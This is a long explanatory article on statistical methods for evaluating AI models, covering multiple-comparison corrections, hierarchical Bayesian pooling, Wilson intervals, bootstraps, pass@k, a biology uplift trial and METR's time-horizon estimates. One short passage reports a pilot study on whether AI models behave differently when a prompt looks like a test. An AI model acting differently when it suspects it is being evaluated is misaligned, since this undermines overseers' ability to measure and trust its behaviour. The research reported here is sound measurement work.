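Six AI models form 15 pairs, and ten form 45. If all ten were equally good and the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level would be about 90%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction limits it by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 15 comparisons among six models must reach the 0.33% level. With this stricter threshold, evaluators miss more real differences.

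#### The argument that pooling is enough

HiBayES does not correct for multiple comparisons. The best-known argument for this approach is in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012). A classical correction widens the intervals and leaves the estimates unchanged, while partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other.

In the simple normal case, pooling multiplies the difference between two groups by the shrinkage weight ω, but multiplies the standard deviation of that difference by only √ω. The z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard deviation, is therefore multiplied by √ω. If the groups are similar and the data noisy, ω might be 0.2, and a z-score of 3 would fall to 1.3. If ω is 0.95, it would fall only to 2.9.

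Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations based on the eight schools that coached students for the SAT. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and the schools' standard errors ranged from 9 to 18, so most observed differences were noise. Separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, while the hierarchical model did so in 5%. Of the significant differences, 63% had the right sign with separate estimates and 89% with the hierarchical model.

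Pooling can also be less cautious than a correction for multiple comparisons. When Gelman and colleagues compared the mathematics scores of US states, the hierarchical model supported more confident claims than the corrected tests did. The states really differed, and the large samples left little noise.

#### When the argument holds

Gelman and colleagues assume that the groups are exchangeable, and they would not pool every combination of several treatments, outcomes and subgroups as if they were alike. They also consider true differences of exactly zero implausible in social science, so they worry more about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong. This view is reasonable for AI models from different companies, but less so for a developer who tries twenty small changes to a prompt, most of which may do almost nothing. In a similar case, a study of whether attractive parents have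 more daughters, they accept that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea".

The statistical model must also be right. The blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its argument assumes a correct prior and a correct model of the data.

In *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019) tested how well pooling protects against finding false differences between groups. They simulated 2,016 scenarios with 5, 10 or 20 groups and gave some groups exactly equal true means so they could count the false differences. The hierarchical model never had a higher family-wise error rate than separate estimates, but its rate exceeded 5% in about 73% of the scenarios.

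The result depended mainly on the strength of pooling, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The family-wise error rate fell to 5% at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.65, with more pooling needed when there were many groups or unequal sample sizes. In the simple normal case with equal samples, pooling strength is roughly 1 − ω. Pooling therefore replaces a multiple-comparisons correction only when each group's own data get less than about half the weight, or about a third in the harder cases. That can happen with ten runs per group, but rarely with a thousand questions.

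### Six AI models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six older open-weight AI models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged only from 23.8% to 29.1%, so the choice of method could easily change the ranking. The number of significant differences among the 15 pairs varied accordingly:

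| Method | Significant pairs |
|---|---|
| Paired tests, no correction | 5 |
| Paired tests, Bonferroni correction | 3 |
| Corrected mixed-effects model, Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Non-overlapping 95% intervals (calculated from the published standard errors) | 1 |

The overlap rule finds only the difference between the best and worst AI models. It is strict enough to act as a crude correction for multiple comparisons, but it does not become stricter as the evaluator compares more AI models.

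#### The missing question effect

Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed-effects model with fixed effects for the AI models and a random effect for each subject. The standard error of the difference between two AI models was 1.57 points, about the same as if they had answered different questions. The paired tests gave a standard error of about 1.28 points.

The subject effect made little difference because every AI model answered the same questions in every subject. A hard subject lowers all six scores, so its effect cancels when the analyst subtracts one AI model's score from another's. Question difficulty cancels in the same way, but only if the statistical model includes a question effect. Without one, that difficulty counted as random noise.

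Mandujano Reyes then added a random effect for each question within its subject. The residual variance, which no effect explains, fell from 0.183 to 0.127. The standard error of a difference between two AI models is √(2 × residual variance/1,497), so it fell to 1.30 points. The evidence that the six AI models were not all equally accurate also became stronger. The p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if all six were equally accurate, fell from 0.009 to 0.0005.

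The first statistical model was wrong, and only the comparison with the paired tests, a simpler method, revealed this. An earlier draft had treated the mismatch as a disagreement between two defensible statistical models. An evaluator who fits a mixed-effects model to shared tasks should run the same check. If the standard errors are close to those expected had each AI model been given a separate set of tasks, the mixed-effects model probably lacks a task effect.

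The corrected version still differs slightly from the paired tests. It assigns every pair the same standard error, while the standard errors from the paired tests ranged from 1.13 to 1.40 points. The smallest was for Yi-6B and its chat version, which probably make many of the same mistakes. The two methods also give different results for one pair, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, but only because its p-value in the mixed-effects model was 0.0034 and the cutoff was 0.0033. That difference is too small to justify changing one's view of the two AI models.

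#### What pooling would have changed

The study treats the AI models as fixed effects, so it does not pool them. Based on the published figures, a hierarchical model would have given each AI model's own score a weight of about 0.77. Pooling would have reduced the z-scores by about 12%, and all five uncorrected differences would still have passed the usual 1.96 cutoff. On Ogle and colleagues' scale, the strength of pooling would be about 0.23, well below the level at which it can replace a correction.

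The two differences that did not pass the Bonferroni correction may still be real. Mandujano Reyes had the six AI models' answers to all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and could have used the 10,535 outside the sample to check which differences held up, but the study does not do this. In a separate simulation, four AI models were equally good, so any difference found between them was false. With 400 shared questions, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, and Bonferroni-corrected tests did so 4% of the time.

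#### Which comparisons to count

The correction also depends on which comparisons the evaluator planned. If the evaluator had planned only to compare Mistral-7B-v0.1 with the other five AI models, there would have been 5 tests instead of 15, and the cutoff would have been 0.01. Mistral-7B-v0.1's lead over Qwen1.5-7B-Chat (p = 0.009) would then have counted as significant.

Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that how to handle multiple comparisons depends on the situation. A developer looking for promising prompts can tolerate some false leads, because a second test will expose them. A government that restricts an AI model because it seems more dangerous than its rivals can tolerate fewer errors, whether false alarms or missed dangers.

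No correction for multiple comparisons works if the evaluator chooses the comparisons after seeing the scores, because nobody can count the tests the evaluator would have run on different data. *In one of life's horrible ironies* (Gelman, 2014) describes how Gelman came to spend a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons after co-writing a paper that said this was usually unnecessary. The post cites later work on how the problem can arise even when researchers state their hypothesis in advance and don't search for significant results. An evaluator can reduce the risk by listing the comparisons before the test and publishing the results for all of them.

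## Tests of hierarchical models against simpler methods

Researchers use different measures to test statistical methods for AI evaluations. Some check coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value. They usually check width too, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value but is useless. Others check stability, meaning how little an estimate moves when the amount of data changes, or error, meaning how far an estimate falls from the truth. Researchers can measure width and stability on any dataset, but they need a known true value to measure coverage and error, so they have to simulate evaluations or draw small samples from a large one.

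### Textbook intervals with 3 to 100 results

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each size, for a total of 80,000.

Even with 100 results, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The same set-up implies coverage of about 77% with ten results and 50% with three. Coverage is low mainly because the interval has zero width when every run passes or every run fails, which happens in half of these simulated evaluations with three results. An ordinary bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling from ten passes always gives ten passes.

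A non-Bayesian alternative from 1927, the Wilson interval, avoids this. The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed share of passes. The Wilson method instead tries every possible true rate, calculates the standard error that rate would produce, and keeps the rates for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors. With k passes in n runs, an observed share p = k/n and z = 1.96, the result is

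centre = (k + z²/2)/(n + z²),

half-width = z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)/(n + z²).

Since z² is about 3.84, the centre of the Wilson interval is the pass rate after adding 3.84 imaginary runs, half of them passes. This is the pooling formula with a shared mean of 50% and a strength of 3.84, although it uses no data from other tasks. For task A in the invented table, which passed all five runs, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. The credible interval from a flat prior, with 2.5% of the probability cut off each end, was 54% to 99.6%.

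In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both had good coverage at every sample size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found similarly good coverage for the Wilson interval with samples of 10 to 250. A Bayesian analysis therefore offers no clear advantage over the simpler Wilson formula for one AI model and independent questions.

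An interval with good average coverage can still fall below 95% coverage at some true rates. With ten runs and a true rate of 95%, both methods' intervals contain the true rate about 91% of the time. If an AI model always passes a task, a credible interval that cuts off 2.5% at each end never includes the true rate of 100%, whereas the Wilson interval always does. A highest posterior density interval (HPDI) that extends to 100% fixes this problem, which matters for agent benchmarks with many tasks that models always pass or always fail.

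### Clustered questions

The case for a hierarchical model is stronger when questions come in groups. Bowyer and colleagues gave each group its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the AI model's overall rate. They compared a hierarchical beta-binomial model with textbook and clustered standard errors, bootstraps, and Wilson intervals that ignored the groups. Only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size tested.

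However, they simulated the data from the same equations and priors that the hierarchical model used, which guarantees its success. Among all simulated evaluations that produce the same results, the true rates are distributed exactly as in the posterior, so 95% of them lie inside the 95% credible interval. This holds for any Bayesian analysis that matches its simulation, even if both are unrealistic. The other methods' failure is therefore more informative than the hierarchical model's success.

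The researchers also tested the methods when the prior was wrong. They concentrated the true overall rates around 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%, while the analysis still treated every rate as equally likely. The hierarchical model's coverage stayed close to the target, and the other methods still performed poorly in small samples. With independent questions, similar mismatches made the Bayesian intervals too wide when there were few results, which is safer than making them too narrow. These tests are good evidence that a flat prior on the overall rate does little harm.

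The simulations are much weaker evidence about the prior on variation between groups. Every clustered test, including those with fixed overall rates, drew the pooling strength c from the same distribution that the analysis assumed, an exponential with a mean of 1. Fewer than 1 in 100 draws from it exceed 5. Tasks from the same code repository in SWE-Bench-Verified had a typical correlation of 0.034, which corresponds to a c of about 28, so the simulations practically never include groups that similar to each other.

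This prior also assumes much more variation between groups than the HalfNormal(0.1) prior in HiBayES. For an overall rate of 50%, its median value of c implies that group success rates have a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points for the median of HalfNormal(0.1). Good coverage in these simulations is therefore no evidence that HiBayES's published settings would have good coverage.

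#### Simpler methods that allow for groups

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for small clustered datasets. Anglin has since tested some such methods on texts grouped by author, and found that simple formulas can give accurate confidence intervals after two adjustments. The first replaces the number of results with the effective sample size, which is the number of results divided by the design effect. The second replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, because a standard error based on few groups is itself uncertain.

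The second adjustment is easy to overlook. Even if task averages are exactly normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side covers the true mean only about 92% of the time with ten tasks, 88% with five and 81% with three. With five tasks, 95% coverage requires a multiplier of 2.78.

We can apply several of these methods to the invented table, where the effective sample size is 5.4.

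| Method | 95% interval for performance on similar tasks |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula, 25 independent runs | 21% to 59% |
| Wilson, 25 independent runs | 23% to 59% |
| Clustered standard error | 3% to 77% |
| Wilson with both adjustments | 8% to 84% |
| Hierarchical beta-binomial with Bowyer and colleagues' priors | 14% to 73% |

Accounting for the grouping of runs gives the biggest improvement. Using the hierarchical model instead of the adjusted Wilson interval narrows the interval by another 17 points, but five tasks are too few to tell whether that extra precision is real or comes from the priors.

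### A bootstrap on simulated agent runs

A test with more realistic agent data also favoured a method without priors. For *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues built DigiWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate 15 imitation phone apps. Each app has scenarios, such as sending a payment, and each scenario has configurations that change details like the account data or the colour scheme.

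They simulated evaluations with 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 runs per configuration, and based the success rates and their variation on real DigiWorld results. Then they checked how often bootstrap intervals contained the true overall score:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
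| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The scenarios were the main source of variation, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, compared with 5 for configurations. A bootstrap that redraws only runs leaves out both sources of variation. The full version treats the 15 apps as fixed, so its interval does not apply to other apps.

This is good evidence that an evaluator with 120 scenarios can get a sound error bar without assuming a shared distribution. The comparison did not include a hierarchical Bayesian model, so it does not show that the bootstrap beats one. The result also does not carry over to data with only a handful of groups, where the cluster bootstrap failed badly in Qiu's tests. Anglin found a different problem with bootstraps that resample both groups and the results within them. These were too cautious when each group had only a few results.

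D'Oro and colleagues also tested intervals for single configurations. With three runs, textbook intervals covered the true success rate 25% of the time, and Wilson intervals about 95%. But about 68% of the real configurations had no successes, and the simulation assigned these configurations true success rates averaging 12.5%. If the agents could never do some of those tasks, a zero-width interval at 0% would have been correct for those tasks. The ranking of the two methods is believable, but the 25% figure depends on the success rates the simulation assigned.

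They also measured the expected loss in success rate from wrong decisions. For each app, they multiplied the chance of choosing the worse of two AI models by the difference in their success rates. Using the full bootstrap instead of textbook intervals reduced the total from 9.8% to 6.0%, because the bootstrap made no recommendation for three apps where the evidence was weak. But the calculation counts no loss for those apps, even though a company that needs an agent still has to pick one.

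### The four-method comparison and its stability result

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) is the most direct test of the methods in HiBayES. It compares "naive" confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups, and hierarchical Bayesian regressions. The researchers used question-and-answer benchmarks and one agent benchmark, on which they also varied the amount of data.

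In the reported tests, methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates and could produce apparent differences between AI models that did not exist. The hierarchical regressions were less biased on the question-and-answer benchmarks. On the agent benchmark, their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

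The abstract does not define bias. Bias is an estimate's average over repeated evaluations minus the true value, which is unknown for a real benchmark. Two methods can also differ because they estimate different things. In the coding and reasoning example, the simple average gave every item equal weight and HiBayES gave the two domains equal weight, and neither figure is biased for its own target.

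#### Why a stable estimate can be wrong

The fourfold difference in sensitivity is harder to interpret than it looks. In the simple normal case with a fixed shared mean, an estimate that gives the data a weight of 25% moves exactly a quarter as much as the data do, even if the shared mean is completely wrong.

*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) derives the trade-off while describing a program that tracks how reliably an agent's skills work. Suppose the true success rate is θ and there are n runs. The simple average has an expected squared error of θ(1 − θ)/n. With a prior mean of m and a pooling strength of c, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of

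(nθ(1 − θ) + c²(m − θ)²)/(n + c)².

The first part is noise, which falls as c rises, and the second is squared bias, which grows if m is wrong. This table applies the formula to ten runs with a true success rate of 90% and a prior mean of 50%. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Estimate | Average estimate | Standard deviation over repeated evaluations | Typical error |
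|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 90% | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Pooled, c = 2 | 83% | 7.9 points | 10.3 points |
| Pooled, c = 20 | 63% | 3.2 points | 26.9 points |

The estimate with the strongest pooling is three times as stable as the simple average, but its error is almost three times as large. With weak pooling (c = 2), however, the pooled estimate has a lower expected error than the simple average whenever the true rate is between about 14% and 86%.

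The cluster bootstrap is also an odd method to compare against on this measure, because it is mainly a way to calculate an error bar. Its central estimate normally uses only the tasks in the sample, so the comparison is between pooling and no pooling. Like any unpooled estimate, it will change when the sample shrinks.

The stability of the small-sample estimates would be good evidence of accuracy if they also stayed close to an independent reference, such as the raw difference between high and low reasoning effort in the full dataset. Agreement with the same hierarchical model fitted to more data is weaker evidence, because a narrow prior could pull both estimates in the same direction.

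### Narrower intervals at NIST

Keller and colleagues at NIST compared generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) with methods that use no regression, both on simulated data and on the answers of 22 AI models to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. Well-specified GLMMs gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from the simpler methods, with narrower intervals.

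The intervals for generalized accuracy narrow for two separate reasons in these results. They are widest with the simple average. Averaging several runs of each question narrows them by adding data, which requires no regression. The GLMM narrows them further by adding assumptions, for example about how question difficulties are distributed.

The additional narrowing is an improvement only if the interval still contains the true value often enough. In the simulation, where the true accuracy was known, Keller and colleagues found that GLMMs could estimate it correctly and with less uncertainty. The true generalized accuracy on the real benchmarks is unknown, so the justification for the narrower intervals there has to come from the simulation. It also matters that the GLMM is "well specified", because leaving out a question effect can change the standard error considerably, as the corrected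 MMLU-Pro analysis showed.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller, 20-item pilot on whether AI models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with a random effect for each item, which gave a narrower interval than clustered standard errors did. They attribute this partly to the assumption that the items were exchangeable and partly to a fast approximation of the posterior that makes its tails too thin in small samples. The narrowing due to the approximation was an error, because thin tails shorten an interval without adding any information.

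### Predicting results that the analyst held back

Researchers can also hide part of a real dataset and check how well each method predicts the hidden part. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, did this for four sets of prompts designed to make AI models misbehave. They ran two small language models 25 times on each prompt. Their method groups prompts with similar wording, estimates the number of groups from the data, and gives all prompts in a group the same success rate.

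In one test, the prompts were divided into five parts, and each part was predicted from the other four. The hierarchical model's average error was 4% to 73% lower than that of simpler methods. On one set, the error was 12.2 with grouping, while the same Bayesian analysis without groups and the simple average both had an error of 45.5. Almost all of the improvement on that set therefore came from knowing which prompts were alike, rather than from using priors and posteriors.

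Two features of the study limit what it shows about partial pooling. The method pools completely within each group and not at all between groups, so it has no shrinkage weight to test. The researchers also used human labels to ensure that each part contained prompts of every kind, so the method always had prompts similar to the hidden ones to learn from. Predicting results on a new kind of prompt would be harder.

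Even when the method predicted better, its intervals could still be unreliable. For one AI model on the same set, it estimated an overall success rate of 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%. With human-labelled groups, the estimate was 20%, below that interval. The interval allowed for uncertainty about the number of groups, but not enough for how differently a person might group the prompts.

#### Held-out results from agents and security tools

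*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI tools can rediscover real software vulnerabilities that other AI systems had found. The researchers fitted four models with an ability for each tool and a difficulty for each vulnerability, and compared their predictions by leave-one-out cross-validation. The beta-binomial version's log predictive score was 155 points higher than the binomial version's, with a standard error of 21. Giving each vulnerability its own discrimination parameter did not measurably improve the predictions.

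In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek compared similar statistical models on the mathematics exam AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial version again fitted much better. The rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. The hierarchical model would therefore have added almost nothing for an evaluator who only wanted a ranking from a complete set of results, but it would have given a more realistic error bar for judging whether two neighbouring agents really differed.

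Both results support using a beta-binomial model when repeated runs agree too often. But they mostly compare elaborate statistical models with each other, so they do not measure how much partial pooling reduces the error in a score.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a hierarchical model as a rule for ending an evaluation early. AISI's optstop program stops repeating a question, or stops a whole group of questions, once its credible interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine settings with about 200 questions and ten runs per question, optstop would have removed 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the final score by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

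Both the full and shortened scores in that test were simple averages over items, so the small difference between them is not evidence that pooled estimates are more accurate. After the first few runs, repeating the 200 items also changes the score little. To show that the hierarchical model itself saves money, an evaluator would need to compare it with a cheap fixed rule, such as running every item three times.

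### Success over many attempts

Pooling is more clearly useful when the evaluator wants to estimate a quantity that depends on how success rates vary between tasks, not just on their average. One example is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which evaluators sometimes report because an attacker who can retry may need only one success. Another is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which may matter more to a company that depends on an agent.

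Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate from the invented table what share of tasks the AI model would solve at least once in 50 attempts. Using each task's observed success rate gives 60%, because tasks D and E have observed rates of zero and this method treats them as unsolvable. A beta-binomial model with a mean of 40% and a c of 0.39 gives 68%, because it allows for the AI model eventually solving a task that it failed five times.

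The higher figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. If tasks D and E are impossible for the AI model, 60% is correct. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, tested empirical Bayes estimates of pass@k on three coding benchmarks and found that the benefits differed between them. Including a separate probability that a task is impossible was particularly useful where many tasks had success rates near zero.

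*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of several beta distributions, which can represent separate clusters of easy, middling and hard tasks. Its estimate of pass^k is a weighted average over the components. For a component with parameters α and β, the chance of k successes in a row is

(α/(α + β)) × ((α + 1)/(α + β + 1)) × … × ((α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)).

Each factor is higher than the one before, because a run of successes suggests that the task is easy. Multiplying the average success rate by itself k times leaves out this increase. For the single beta distribution fitted to the invented table, the chance of five passes in a row is 26%, while 0.4⁵ is 1%.

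A mixture is more flexible but has more parameters. An evaluator cannot determine the number of clusters from five tasks, so they need either many tasks or strong outside information.

### From full-size benchmarks to ten tasks

The studies differ both in what they count as better and in the amount of data behind the verdict.

| Study | What counts as better | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | Correct coverage, then narrower intervals | 3 to 100 simulated results |
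| D'Oro and colleagues | Correct coverage, fewer costly mistakes | 120 simulated scenarios with 81 runs each |
| *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* | Less bias, more stability | Question-and-answer benchmarks and one agent benchmark |
| Keller and colleagues | Correct estimates with narrower intervals | Simulations, and 22 AI models on three benchmarks |
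| Llewellyn and colleagues | Lower error on hidden prompts | Four prompt sets, 25 runs per prompt |
| Pilditch | The same score from fewer runs | About 200 items with up to ten runs each |

The narrower intervals found on full-size benchmarks are the result least likely to carry over to ten tasks. The answers of 22 AI models to GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions give a lot of information about how difficulty varies. Ten tasks give far less, so a mixed-effects model that treats its estimate of the variation as exact will produce intervals that are too narrow, and a fully Bayesian version will depend heavily on its priors.

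The lessons about data structure carry over more easily. Running each of ten tasks 50 times still gives a sample of only ten tasks, and two AI models' scores on the same tasks are still paired.

Qiu used the public results for the 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks to test error bars. The same data could directly test the score estimates. A researcher could draw ten tasks at random, estimate an agent's score with several methods, and compare each estimate with the agent's score on the other 490.

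If every task has the same number of runs, pooling one agent's ten task results toward their own mean would barely change its overall score. A hierarchical model that also used the other agents' results could give a much better estimate, because it could adjust for whether the ten tasks were unusually easy or hard.

The earlier example, with a between-task variance of 0.15, a within-task variance of 0.10 and five runs of each of ten tasks, shows how much this could help. If the evaluator knows an older agent's success rates on every task in the bank, and they have a correlation of 0.9 with the new agent's, adjusting for them leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the between-task variance. The standard error falls from √((0.15 + 0.02)/10), or 13 percentage points, to √((0.0285 + 0.02)/10), or 7 points. An ordinary regression on the older agent's success rates could achieve the same reduction, so the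 test should compare the hierarchical model with one.

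## Three applications: a biology trial, time horizons and automated graders

When researchers replace a simple comparison with a hierarchical model, they often change several things at once. The new analysis may pool groups, use more of the data and estimate a different quantity. To judge what pooling added, we have to separate its effect from the effects of the other changes.

### A biology trial with five tasks

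*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to AI models and the web, and 76 access to the web alone. Both groups had eight weeks to work on five tasks. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was passing all three "core" tasks.

With AI help, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI help divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and nine successes were too few to show whether AI help raised or lowered the rate.

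The table gives the results by task, with counts calculated from the published rates and ratios.

| Task | Passed with AI help (of 77) | Passed without (of 76) | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| 2 (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| 3 (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| 4 (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
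| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Four of the five tasks had a ratio above 1, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

#### How the researchers chose a statistical model

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian regressions. Two of them included a random effect for each participant's skill. Within each pair, one regression estimated the effect of AI help separately for each task, and the other used partial pooling across the five tasks. The researchers compared the four by leave-one-out cross-validation, where a higher score means better predictions:

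| | Separate task effects | Partially pooled task effects |
|---|---|---|
| Without participant effects | −364.9 | −362.7 |
| With participant effects | −310.8 | −309.0 |

The selected regression had the best score and included both participant effects and pooling across tasks. But participant effects improved the score by about 54 points and pooling by only about 2, so the comparison is strong evidence for including participant skill and almost no evidence for pooling the tasks.

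The raw counts also show why skill matters. If each person's results on the three core tasks had been independent, only two or three people would have passed all three, but nine did. This is partly because people could attempt task 4 only after succeeding with task 2.

#### Why the estimate rose from 0.79 to 1.32

The chosen regression gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for passing all three core tasks, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval is about half as wide as the plain one on a logarithmic scale. The regression gave a 78% probability that AI help raised the success rate.

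This figure is not comparable with the plain test's p-value of 0.759, which is calculated on the assumption that AI help made no difference.

The estimate moved above 1 mainly because the regression used more data. The plain comparison counted the nine people who passed all three core tasks, while the regression used all 279 passes on individual tasks. People with AI help passed 39% of their tasks and the others 34%. The other regressions gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so partial pooling was not the main cause.

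The extra data help only if the regression correctly describes how success on separate tasks leads to success on all three. The regression links each person's results through one skill level. If AI help mainly got weaker participants through a single task, without producing more people who could do all three, the regression could overstate the effect of AI help on the main outcome.

#### What "a typical task" means

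Hong and colleagues also used the regression to predict the effect on new participants attempting a new task. The predicted risk ratio was 1.42, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They describe this as the effect on a "typical" task of this kind and say it is probably no larger than 2.62.

That upper limit depends on how much the effect of AI help varies between tasks, which is hard to estimate from five tasks. On the logit scale, the five observed effects range from −0.20 to 0.58. This is less variation than chance alone would produce on average, so a method-of-moments estimate of the variance between tasks is zero, although this rough calculation ignores that the same people attempted every task. The true effects could still differ considerably, and the prior largely determines how much difference the regression allows. The paper describes its priors only as weakly informative.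 Its sensitivity analysis compares the four regressions but does not show how far the limit of 2.62 would move under another prior.

Calling a new task "typical" also assumes that it is exchangeable with the five tested. But the researchers chose those five to represent one workflow, and their difficulty varied widely. About 80% of participants passed task 1, while fewer than 10% passed task 5. The risk ratio for a new task depends on its success rate without AI. If AI help multiplies the odds of success by 1.4, it raises a 10% success rate by about a third, to 13.5%, but a 78% rate only to 83%. An estimate for a named task, or for tasks of a stated difficulty, would be easier to interpret.

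Recording partial progress may have helped more than pooling the tasks did. Hong and colleagues divided tasks 2 to 5 into steps and, for each task, fitted a separate regression to how far people got. The probability that AI help increased progress ranged from 81% to 96%. These regressions did not assume a shared distribution across tasks, but getting further through a task is a weaker outcome than completing it.

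### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, and the model may be much faster. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each task from the results of all the AI models. Kwa and colleagues instead set the difficulty equal to the logarithm of the human time, so they could fit each AI model separately. If h is the time horizon, t the human time for a task and β a slope, the equation is

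logit(p) = β × (log h − log t).

When t equals h, the success probability is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

#### How METR calculates the intervals

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The statistician Alexander Barry explains the calculation in a METR note (METR, 2026). Each task gets a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families. For the confidence interval, METR refits the curve to samples from a hierarchical bootstrap of families, tasks and runs. The bootstrap accounts for the grouping of the data, but the regression has no random effects or partial pooling.

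Redrawing the tasks matters because runs of the same task usually agree. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.67, and METR's six runs per task would give about as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

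The intervals are wide and have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little information about how high a strong model's horizon could be. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable. Estimating a 99% horizon would require far more data, about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

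METR has since extended the measure, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks should help set an upper limit on the horizons of strong AI models. However, human times are harder to measure for such tasks, and METR's intervals for the earlier suite left out uncertainty in human times.

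#### Pooling the slopes

Until March 2026, METR's code mistakenly pulled its slopes toward zero. It penalized large values of β², which has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. This made the curves too flat and inflated the 50% horizons of strong AI models. Correcting the mistake lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

In the March note, Barry instead tried partial pooling, pulling each AI model's slope toward the average across all AI models. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull became stronger, so the best version used complete pooling, with a single slope shared by all AI models. This is good evidence that the data on each AI model are too noisy to estimate its slope separately.

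For Claude Opus 4.6, the shared slope lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to a little over 8 and raised the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 95. Under the reasonable alternatives Barry tried, the estimates generally stayed within METR's original intervals.

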